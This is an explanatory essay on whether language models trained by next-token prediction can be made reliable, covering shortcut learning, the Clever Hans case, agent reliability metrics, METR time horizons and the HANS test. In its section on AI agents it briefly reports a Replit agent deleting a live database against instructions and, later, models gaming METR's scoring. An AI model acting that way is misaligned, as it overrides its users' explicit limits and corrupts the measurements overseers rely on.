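# Can AI systems pretrained on statistical shortcuts be made reliable without grounded knowledge?

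## The argument and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT run on these models. They pass legal and medical exams, yet they also make mistakes that a child would avoid. heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of an assessment that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired, mentions counting objects as a simple task at which general-purpose models fail.

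Some critics think such failures are inherent in training a model by prediction. They argue that prediction teaches the model correlations that hold in its training text but do not track what makes an answer right, and that later training cannot turn those correlations into knowledge. Their opponents answer that good enough prediction requires knowledge, or that a system can be trustworthy without it.

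### How developers build a language model

Developers collect a very large body of text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model reads a stretch of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 25% gives a penalty of 1.39, and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. The procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce this penalty slightly. *RLP* (2025), a paper that proposes an addition to this objective, still describes next-token prediction as the standard one. Because the penalty depends only on what people wrote, the model can learn to give a common error a higher probability than a little-known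 fact.

A freshly pretrained model continues the text it is given. Given a question, it may well produce more questions, because lists of questions are common in its training text. Developers therefore fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, typically instructions paired with good responses.

The next stage is feedback training. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes the usual procedure. People rank the model's outputs, and a separate network, the reward model, learns from thousands of these rankings to predict which output people will prefer. The language model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more probable, within limits that keep it from destroying the model's command of language. A variant, Direct Preference Optimization, skips the reward model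 and adjusts the language model directly from the rankings. For a sum or a computer program, an automatic check can supply the score in place of human preferences. According to heise online, developers increasingly look to these later stages for gains in capability.

When a user asks a question, a retrieval system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the passages it finds, together with the question. The model's parameters stay the same. An answer is supported if its claims follow from those passages, but a supported answer can still be false if the passages are wrong or out of date.

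### Clever Hans and the learned shortcut

In 1904 a horse in Berlin named Hans answered arithmetic, spelling and calendar questions by tapping a forefoot. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher, let strangers question Hans without him there, and Hans still answered. A commission of thirteen men looked for tricks that September and found none.

The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied what the questioner knew. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911; first published in German in 1907) reports that Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner had seen the card, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present had. To test addition, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the two men repeated each sum knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31.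 Large blinders had the same effect as the questioner's ignorance. Hans got 89% right when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

Hans was responding to his questioners' posture. They bent forward slightly after asking, to watch his foot, and jerked their heads up very slightly when the count reached the right number. He started tapping at the first movement and stopped at the second. Pfungst confirmed this by controlling the cue himself. When he asked for 3 plus 4 but stayed bent until the count reached 14, Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this sort had the same result. Months of public exhibitions had failed to reveal this because Hans's questioners ordinarily knew the answers, so following the cue always gave the same number as doing the arithmetic.

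Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) brought together many similar cases from machine learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that scores well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder conditions, such as real-world use. One of their examples is a classifier that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-ray scans. It had learned to recognise the hospital, in part from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did badly on scans from new hospitals.

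Developers usually split one collection of data at random, train on one part and test on the other, so both parts come from the same distribution. Du, He and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, write this as P_train(X, Y) = P_test(X, Y), where X is the input and Y the correct label. A distribution shift is any difference between these two distributions. A shortcut passes a test drawn from the training distribution and fails only after a shift, whereas a rule that merely memorised its training examples fails even without one.

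Geirhos and colleagues show the difference with a toy network that sorts pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but fell to random guessing once position no longer indicated the answer, because it had learned location. People would have used shape, but nothing in the training pictures marked shape as the intended rule.

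Larger collections seldom remove the problem, because the cows in them also mostly stand on grass. The usual penalty for classifiers, the negative logarithm also used in pretraining, adds to the problem by encouraging a network to stop learning once it has found a simple rule that works.

### A cue that beats the cause

A learner can favor a shortcut because it predicts the training labels better than the true cause does. Suppose a label takes one of two values, equally often. A true cause matches the label 90% of the time, an incidental cue matches it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. A learner that can use only one of them gets the highest training accuracy by using the cue.

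The best possible learner that uses both the cue and the cause gives the same answers as one that ignores the cause. The evidence from each is the logarithm of its odds of being right, which is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 for the cue and ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 for the cause, so the learner follows the cue whenever the two conflict. Using the cause changes only the learner's confidence, which should be 99.4% when cue and cause agree and 68% when they conflict.

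| Rule | Test data from the same source | Cue becomes random | Cue reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the cue | 95% right | 50% right | 5% right |
| Follow the cause | 90% right | 90% right | 90% right |
| Answer only when both agree | 85.5% right, 0.5% wrong, 14% declined | 45% right, 5% wrong, 50% declined | 4.5% right, 9.5% wrong, 86% declined |

The better rule scores five points lower on the ordinary test. The system in the last row declines to answer when its evidence conflicts. It is nearly useless after the reversal, but it gives a wrong answer in under 10% of cases, compared with 95% for the cue-follower.

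*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) tested image classifiers on a problem of this kind. They had to distinguish handwritten digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9, with each digit coloured red or green. According to *Fishr* (2021), which reuses the task, a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach 75% accuracy. Colour matches the label 90% of the time in one training set and 80% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test set. A classifier trained in the ordinary way learns to rely on colour and therefore fails the test.

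The proposed repair relies on a difference between the two training sets. Colour predicts the label 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other, while shape is equally predictive in both, so a learner can identify colour as the unreliable cue. With the repair, the model scores lower on the training sets but higher on the test set. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which reduces the task to two bits, one for digit class and one for colour, notes that the original proof for a practical form of the method covers only a specialised linear family of cases. Still, the example shows that training can displace a shortcut when the data come from sources in which the shortcut's strength varies. If there is only one source, or the correlation is equally strong in all of them, the learner cannot identify the shortcut by comparing sources.

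### Cristianini's design shortcuts

The computer scientist Nello Cristianini uses "shortcut" differently, to mean a choice by AI's builders to go around a hard problem. *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (Cristianini, 2019) describes three such design shortcuts, which the field adopted from the late 1990s on.

The first shortcut replaced theory with correlation. Early researchers had hoped to learn how language or vision works and build machines on those principles. Their successors tried to reproduce the behaviour without explaining it. Statistical translation programs, for instance, relied mostly on huge tables of memorised phrase pairs. Cristianini (2023), in *To understand AI's problems look at the shortcuts taken to create it*, illustrates this attitude with a quip by Frederick Jelinek, who developed statistical language models at IBM: "Whenever I fire a linguist, our systems performance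 goes up".

Theory-free learning needs large amounts of data, and making data to order is expensive. So developers took data "from the wild", text and images that already existed as a by-product of other activities. They also needed a measure of success for the machine to learn from, and they used proxies instead of explicit feedback. A search engine, for example, would record which results people clicked and treat the click as a sign of relevance, although people also click on things they would not endorse on reflection.

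Cristianini argues that bias, opaque decisions, manipulation and the loss of privacy all follow from these choices, and are hard to repair because the same choices made the technology work. He uses the term "ethical debt" for the later rework that the builders took on when they chose the easier route. He doesn't think the older approach of writing explicit rules was better, since decades of it had failed to produce a program that could tell a cat from a dog. His remedies are partial and reduce accuracy: explainable causal models for some consequential decisions, controls on where training data come from, and learning from what users deliberately communicate.

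A design shortcut makes learned shortcuts more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Builders who have no theory of the task cannot rule out the wrong rule in advance, and data collected in the wild contain incidental correlations. But a system built this way may also learn the right rule, as some classifiers of coloured digits do. Cristianini's case is historical, and most of the harms he lists concern fairness and autonomy more than wrong answers. It gives a reason to expect that making these systems reliable will be difficult, but not that it will be impossible. Feedback training partly reverses the third choice, because human raters state their preferences openly, although the reward model trained to imitate them is again a proxy.

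### The argument in five steps

The critics' case, put in its strongest order, runs as follows.

1. Pretraining rewards whatever helps to predict the next piece of text.
2. Much of what helps to predict is a shortcut.
3. A reliable system must be right when correlations break, or else detect that it may be wrong.
4. Fine-tuning and feedback training adjust a model's shortcuts without replacing them.
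5. Systems built in this way therefore stay unreliable.

Reliability here means that a system behaves consistently under varied conditions and that its failures are predictable and limited in harm. Researchers measure it in several ways, and it differs from average accuracy. AAP's press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* reports that hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model presents as fact, have become less common. That improves accuracy, but users who can't tell which answers are still false gain less than the falling rate suggests.

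Premise 3 leaves two ways to be reliable. One is grounded knowledge, which depends on how the world is and so stays right when surface correlations change. In the worked example, the cause provides this knowledge and the cue doesn't. Many critics add that such knowledge requires grounding, a connection through perception, action or reference between a system's internal states and the things they are about. Philosophers disagree about how much of that connection text can provide. The other way is to recognise doubt, which requires calibration (the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right) and abstention (it declines to answer when its confidence is low). The third row of the table shows that abstention limits the damage even when the system learns nothing more about which signal is the cause.

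Premises 1 and 2 are easy to grant but prove little by themselves, because "much" is not "all" and a model may hold sound rules alongside its shortcuts. The argument therefore depends on premise 4, which concerns whether later training can make the model use the sound rules instead of the shortcuts. Du and colleagues give premise 4 some support by noting that cleaning a dataset removes only the biases that somebody has recognised, and that others may be hard for people to see. However, their survey concentrates on models with fewer than a billion parameters, which are very small by present standards. Geirhos and colleagues report that changing the training data to block a particular shortcut has worked. Premise 4 therefore looks plausible for shortcuts that nobody has noticed, but false for at least some that people have noticed.

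### Two replies

One reply is that premise 2 is false because a model must learn real structure to predict text accurately enough. For example, a model trained on text full of sums can memorise that "3 + 4 =" precedes 7, but there are far more sums of long numbers than it could memorise, and past some point it can lower the penalty further only by learning to add. The same reasoning would apply to grammar, geography and the plots of novels. On this view, pretraining eventually produces a world model, an internal representation of the states of a domain and how they change. *RLP* makes a similar claim, that predicting tokens across large bodies of text induces syntactic, semantic and pragmatic structure that carries over to other tasks.

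The underlying idea is sound. A classifier can discard everything except the one feature that separates its labels, but a model that must reproduce the data cannot. Geirhos and colleagues accept that learning to generate data forces a network to model every variation in them, but add that this alone need not yield useful internal representations, let alone success after a distribution shift. Both points hold in the worked example, where a model that had to predict cause, cue and label together would learn all the relations among them, including the one that survives the shift, and would still follow the cue whenever it conflicted with the cause. The pressure to predict well is also strongest where errors are frequent in the training text and weak for rare situations, which are often the ones in which a correlation breaks.

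The other reply is that the conclusion does not follow even if all four premises are true, because reliability is a property of a whole system's behaviour, whatever knowledge its parts have. A language model is rarely used alone, and developers can add retrieval, automatic checks, other models and people. Cristianini makes a similar point about recommendation systems. He locates the intelligence "at the level of the overall system", since engineers often change the algorithms without users noticing. The update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes a related practice called defence-in-depth, in which developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does limited harm.

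The case of Clever Hans shows the limit of this reply. The horse and a questioner who knew the sum were together right at least nine times in ten, but they were useless as a calculator because the questioner had to do the sum first. A surrounding system helps only where checking an answer is easier than finding it. The checks must also fail in different cases from the model and from one another. Three checks that each miss a tenth of all errors let through one error in a thousand if their misses are independent, but one in ten if they all rely on the same shortcut.

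## What reliability means and how AI agents score on it

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It searches the web, runs code or changes database records, often over many steps, so its mistakes can take effect before anyone notices them. An agent made by Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, contrary to the airline's policy, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. A Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay damages.

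In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) use such cases to argue that developers' usual measure, accuracy (the share of tasks an agent completes), is the wrong one. Two file-management agents could each complete 80% of their tasks, but one might fail by putting files in the wrong folder and the other by permanently deleting shared documents.

### Four dimensions from aviation and nuclear power

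The Princeton University researchers looked for a better measure in industries where a failure can kill people. Before certifying a machine, regulators there consider its average performance, but also how it behaves under stress, how it fails and how bad the worst failure would be. The researchers drew four dimensions of reliability from these practices.

| Dimension | Question | A practice behind it | Test for AI agents |
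|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing under the same conditions? | US aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically | Repeat each task |
| Robustness | Does performance hold when conditions change? | Aircraft sensors must pass tests in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration | Reword requests, change data formats, make tools fail |
| Predictability | Can the agent tell when it is likely to fail? | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor could fail | Ask the agent how confident it is |
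| Safety | How much harm do failures do? | US aviation aims for at most one catastrophic error per billion flight hours | Check for broken rules and rate the harm |

Rabanser and colleagues found the same four concerns, under different names, in car safety, rail signalling and industrial process control. They infer that these concerns apply to reliability in general and are not specific to any one technology.

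Reliability engineers define reliability more exactly, as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. This older definition requires an agreed meaning of "failure", a known mix of demands on the system and limits on its operating conditions. The Princeton researchers accept that AI agents have none of these yet, and offer their dimensions of reliability as a working measure until they do.

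Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, set a stricter standard. They count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. They count it as a success if the system detects a gap in its reasoning and declines to answer or asks a person. Clever Hans would have scored well on consistency when his questioners knew the answers, but he would have failed this standard every time.

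The stricter standard favours the critics, since sound reasoning without grounded knowledge is much harder to achieve than reliable behaviour. It is also harder to apply because, as Pan and colleagues note, the reasoning a language model writes out may not match the process that produced its answer.

### How the study computes its scores

The study has twelve measures. The simplest is outcome consistency. The researchers run each task several times and record p, the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. The task scores (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all T tasks:

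C = (1/T) × Σ (2p − 1)²

A task that the agent solves in four of five runs has p = 0.8 and scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. A task it solves in three of five runs scores 0.04. A task it solves in all five runs scores 1, and so does a task it never solves, because an agent that always fails is still consistent.

Two agents with 60% accuracy can therefore get very different scores. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 scores 1, while one that solves every task in three runs out of five scores 0.04. A company can avoid giving the first agent the tasks it fails, but it can't do this with the second, which fails at every task some of the time. Five runs give only a rough estimate, however. If success on every task were a coin toss, the agent would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would have the same result in four or five runs by luck.

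Other consistency measures compare runs by the actions the agent takes, the order of those actions, and what each run costs. Robustness is the agent's accuracy under changed conditions divided by its original accuracy. If accuracy falls from 60% to 48% when the researchers reword the requests, the agent scores 0.8.

Predictability has two parts, calibration and discrimination. Discrimination is whether the agent states higher confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that completes 70% of its tasks and always states 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, because its confidence matches its success rate. But it has no discrimination, so its confidence doesn't help a user decide which results to check. Abstention depends on discrimination, because a system has to identify its likely errors to decline the right tasks.

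The Brier score combines both parts. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The agent that always states 70% scores 0.79. An agent with the same accuracy that states 95% on its successes and 30% on its failures scores 0.97.

The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a rule violation and the average severity of those violations. Rabanser and colleagues leave it out of the overall score, which averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still get a good average score.

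### What fifteen models scored

The study uses two sets of tasks to test 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically get over 90% right. In τ-bench, a simulated customer asks an airline's agent to book, change or cancel a flight, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study uses the other 26.

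Each agent did every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, the researchers turned off the random sampling that normally varies a model's output. They also had another model, GPT-4o, reword each task five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of ordinary users. In a further test, each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error. Another test changed the format of the data, for example from "14:00" to "2:00 PM". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o checked the records for broken rules.

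Overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose much more. The reliability gain was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Even this gain may partly reflect accuracy, because higher accuracy tends to improve the Brier score. For example, an agent that completes 95% of its tasks and states 95% confidence every time scores 0.95, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures.

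The dimensions improved unevenly:

- **Consistency** stayed low. Agents often failed on a second attempt at a task they had already solved. They tended to choose the same kinds of action each time, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so.
- **Robustness** was high for tool faults and changed formats. Rewording caused more trouble, and the models differed widely in how well they coped with it.
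- **Predictability** improved in one respect. Recent models have better calibration, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench. On GAIA it did not, and some of the newest models did worse than older ones.
- **Safety** improved. The newest models broke fewer rules, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. The most common was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

The trouble with rewording fits the critics' account, because a model that relied on surface cues would do worse when the wording changed but the task stayed the same. The inconsistency between identical runs needs a different explanation, because a shortcut, like any fixed rule, gives the same answer to the same input. A classifier that sorts digits by colour would score perfectly on outcome consistency. With random sampling off, the remaining variation comes from sources such as tiny rounding differences in the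 provider's computers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models also vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Replacing a model's shortcuts with sound rules would therefore not necessarily make it consistent.

The results on confidence matter more for the argument, because to be reliable without grounded knowledge, an agent has to recognise when it might be wrong. With better calibration, a company can estimate how many of an agent's answers will be wrong. To know which answers to send to a person, the company needs the agent to have good discrimination, which has not generally improved on GAIA. However, the study measured confidence only by asking the agents how sure they were, because users of commercial models seldom have access to anything else, such as the model's internal probabilities.

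The study has other limits, most of which its authors state. It used only two sets of tasks, a narrow sample of what agents do. The researchers ran each set with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold could change the results. The safety scores depend on a language model's judgement. Turning off random sampling may make the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The researchers also chose which qualities to measure, and some users will not want all of them. For example, a brainstorming tool is less useful if it always produces the same ideas.

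Errors in the tests can also look like errors in the agents. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that is confident in a correct answer looks overconfident. Almost every agent had better predictability on the 26 verified airline tasks than on the full set of 50.

### Would enough capability make agents reliable?

One objection to the study is that a sufficiently capable model would be reliable anyway, because an agent that never fails is consistent and can always state 100% confidence and be right. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this is true at perfect accuracy, but answer that agents are far from it on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Until agents reach perfect accuracy, two that are equally accurate can differ in whether anyone can foresee their failures.

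The objection holds in part, because higher accuracy raises the lowest possible score for outcome consistency. For a given accuracy a, that minimum is (2a − 1)², which occurs when the agent has the same chance of success on every task. It is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%, so the effect is strong only once accuracy is already high. Accuracy sets no such limit on harm, since an agent that fails only one task in a hundred may delete the database when it does.

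How much this matters depends on whether someone reviews the output before it is used. A programmer who reviews an agent's code can tolerate one bad suggestion in ten. If the same agent worked unattended, nobody would catch the mistake before it took effect. The researchers conclude that the more autonomy an agent has, the more reliable it should be.

### Longer tasks and higher success rates

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. Skilled people first do the tasks, which are mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their times set the task lengths. A model then attempts over a hundred tasks, normally six times each, and reviewers rescore runs in which it gamed the scoring. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* fits a curve to the results. The 50% time horizon is the task length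 at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model works on it.

Requiring a higher success rate shortens the horizon considerably. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80% horizons were roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model it tested, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes.

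Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose a long task is a chain of small steps and one failed step ruins the whole. If the agent has the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of human work, its success rate decays like a radioactive substance, with the 50% horizon as its half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing Monday's and Tuesday's. If H is the 50% horizon, the horizon for a success rate p is

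H × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For a 16-hour horizon at a 50% success rate, this gives about 5 hours at 80% and 14 minutes at 99%. Going from 99% to 99.9% divides the horizon by about ten, as does each additional nine.

Hamilton (2026) then tested this on METR's data with a more flexible formula, the Weibull distribution, in which the failure rate can change as a task goes on. A parameter k describes the change. At k = 1 the failure rate is constant, and below 1 it falls. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted the correction and put k at about 0.6 for most models. The horizon then becomes H × (ln(p) / ln(0.5))^(1/k), which changes the results considerably:

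| Required success rate | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 80% | 5 hours 9 minutes | 2 hours 25 minutes |
| 90% | 2 hours 26 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 99% | 14 minutes | 50 seconds |

A falling failure rate means that tasks longer than the 50% horizon succeed more often than Ord's first model predicted, but shorter tasks succeed less often. With half of all attempts still failing by the 16-hour mark, more of those failures must come early. Human testers had an even lower k, about 0.37. Hamilton takes this to suggest that people who get through the start of a task rarely fail later, perhaps because they correct their errors better. Ord had suggested that the pattern might instead come from mixing people of different ability, which would produce it even if no one's own failure rate fell.

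METR's chart includes a recent model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of such measurements, the commentator Ramez Naam reads the model's 80% horizon from that chart as 4 hours. That is less than the 5 hours that a constant failure rate implies for a 16-hour model and more than the 2 hours 25 minutes in the other column. This rough comparison can't settle which formula is right. When METR added the model in May 2026, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its set of tasks.

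METR's results also suggest that whether an agent fails depends partly on which task it gets. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, GPT-5 would have succeeded in all six runs on only about one task in 64. Tasks of similar length evidently differ a lot in difficulty for the model. GPT-5 therefore looks more consistent than the Princeton results suggest, and someone who can recognise the hard tasks in advance could predict many of its failures.

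Nobody has measured a 99% horizon well. METR doesn't report one because it would need many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to grow at a similar pace to the others. That may be so, but knowing the growth rate does little to establish how long the horizon is. Hamilton's formula and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, yet Ord notes that Hamilton's gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. According to Hamilton, distinguishing the two formulas at a failure rate of 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

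METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks from the company's own research doubled from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam calculates that agents at OpenAI reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, even after adjusting in their favour for impossible tasks and broken tools. His figure for Google is about 9 minutes. These numbers are estimates from company data, and the task lengths are based on the time of people who know their projects far better than METR's testers do. Some of the gap with METR's chart therefore comes from how task length is measured.

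METR has since widened its tests, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented the new results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The update added much longer tasks and some that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one of the judgement tasks, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Capability has grown fastest on tasks where a program can check the answer, so a time horizon measured on such tasks is a poor guide to reliability on others.

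### Being reliable and being known to be reliable

A system may be reliable without anyone being able to show it. Suppose it fails each test independently with probability f. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − f)^n. If f is 3/n, this chance is about 5%. A tester who sees n successes in a row can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures |
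|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |

A single failure raises the last figure to about 474,000. By the same reasoning, passing all 26 verified airline tasks would show only that an agent's failure rate is below about 11%. Repeating the tasks five times would not help much, because we want to know how the agent does on tasks it hasn't seen.

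Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini argued in 1993 that testing alone cannot establish very low failure rates in safety-critical software. Showing by testing that software meets the aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one, or about 340 years of continuous operation for a thousand aircraft. Aviation standards therefore also regulate how engineers develop the software and require them to specify the conditions in which it will run. These engineers can usually explain why their program does what it does. Builders who took Cristianini's first shortcut, replacing theory with data, have much less of this evidence and must rely more on tests.

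The calculation also assumes that the tests are representative, meaning they have the same mix of demands as real use. This assumption is dangerous when a system relies on shortcuts. A system might always be right while a certain correlation holds and always wrong when it breaks. If the correlation holds throughout the test collection, the system can pass 300,000 tests and appear to fail less than once in 100,000 demands. If the correlation breaks in 2% of real cases, the true failure rate is 2%, or 2,000 times higher. Another million tests from the same collection would only make the tester more confident in the wrong figure.

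Random sampling doesn't solve this for agents, because there is no fixed population to sample from. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. They recommend test sets that generate new variations, with renamed fields, reordered data and injected faults. This is Pfungst's method of changing one condition at a time, and it can expose a shortcut that someone suspects. It can't give a failure rate for real use, because the tester chooses how often each variation appears. It can also miss correlations that the tester didn't think to break.

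Tests drawn from actual use come closer to being representative. An airline could pick 300 of last month's customer requests at random and have staff check how the agent handled each one. If they found no failures, that would support a claim that the agent fails on fewer than one request in a hundred. That may be enough if a person approves the agent's refunds. The claim holds only while conditions stay the same, and Pan and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts whenever the model, its instructions, its tools or its documents change.

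## Sentence patterns that stand in for meaning

Some of the clearest examples of shortcuts that ordinary tests miss come from natural language inference. In this task, a program reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise implies that the hypothesis is true (entailment), implies that it is false (contradiction), or does neither (neutral). The task seems to require understanding. In 2019, BERT, an early pretrained language model from Google, answered 84% of the questions correctly on a standard test set called MNLI. BERT was pretrained mainly to fill in hidden words, which is similar to predicting the next word.

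### Word overlap and the HANS test

*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested whether models like BERT were mostly comparing words. "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge", and a program could get this right just by checking that every word of the second sentence appears in the first. The same rule gives the wrong answer for "The actor was paid by the judge", which contains the same words but doesn't imply that the actor paid anyone.

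The HANS test contains 30,000 sentence pairs, made by filling templates with a small vocabulary. It covers three versions of the word-matching rule. Each version gives the right answer for half of its pairs and the wrong answer for the rest.

| Rule: answer "entailment" if... | A pair for which the rule is wrong | BERT's accuracy where the rule is right | BERT's accuracy where the rule is wrong |
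|---|---|---|---|
| the premise contains every word of the hypothesis | "The doctor was paid by the actor." / "The doctor paid the actor." | 95% | 16% |
| the hypothesis is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced." / "The actor danced." | 99% | 4% |
| the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran." / "The artist slept." | 98% | 16% |

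HANS allows only two answers, entailment or not, so guessing would score 50%. Three older models without such pretraining scored between 1% and 11% where the rules fail. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 online workers averaged 76%. The workers did about equally well on both halves of the test, so word matching doesn't explain their mistakes.

MNLI's training examples encourage models to learn the rule. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 examples that fit its broadest version and 261 that contradict it. About half of the 261 were pairs such as "I don't care" and "I care", which a model can handle with a second shortcut, answering "contradiction" if only the premise contains a negation.

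BERT probably had the grammatical information it needed. Earlier research had found that it did well at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling a subject from an object. Yet it scored 0% on pairs that swap the two, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". McCoy and colleagues conclude that MNLI gave the model little evidence of how grammar bears on inference. BERT's failures disappeared when they added HANS-like examples to its training data.

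This case supports part of the critics' argument, that a model can hold sound knowledge and still follow a shortcut after fine-tuning. But the critics trace shortcuts to pretraining, and BERT seems to have learned this one from the fine-tuning examples.

### What pretraining changed

Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a model without pretraining did worse on HANS, which suggests that pretraining is not the source of the problem. They compared BERT with a copy of the same network that had not been pretrained, and with RoBERTa, which has BERT's design but learned from ten times as much text. They also tested the models on PAWS, where the task is to decide whether two questions mean the same thing. The paired questions share most of their words but often differ in meaning, like "Are all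 dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

| Model | Pretraining text | MNLI | HANS | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT's network without pretraining | none | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT, base size | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT, large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa, base size | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa, large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

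Larger models and more pretraining text both improved scores on HANS, but those scores average the two halves of the test. If the large RoBERTa got nearly all of the easy half right, its 77% overall means it got only about 54% right on the half where word matching fails.

Tu and colleagues credit the improvement to rare counterexamples in the fine-tuning data. By their count, MNLI's 393,000 training examples include 727 in which the premise contains every word of the hypothesis but doesn't entail it. To test this, they removed non-entailment examples from the training set, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models did little better than guessing on HANS. Removing the same number of examples at random did not have this effect. Pretraining had therefore made the models better at learning from a few exceptions,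 but had not taught them to avoid word matching.

The explanation also accounts for PAWS, where pretraining hardly helped. The training data for that task contain only 247 comparable counterexamples, and the sentences are longer and grammatically more complex. A model needs more counterexamples when the correct rule is harder to learn. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS, even with about 12,000 examples.

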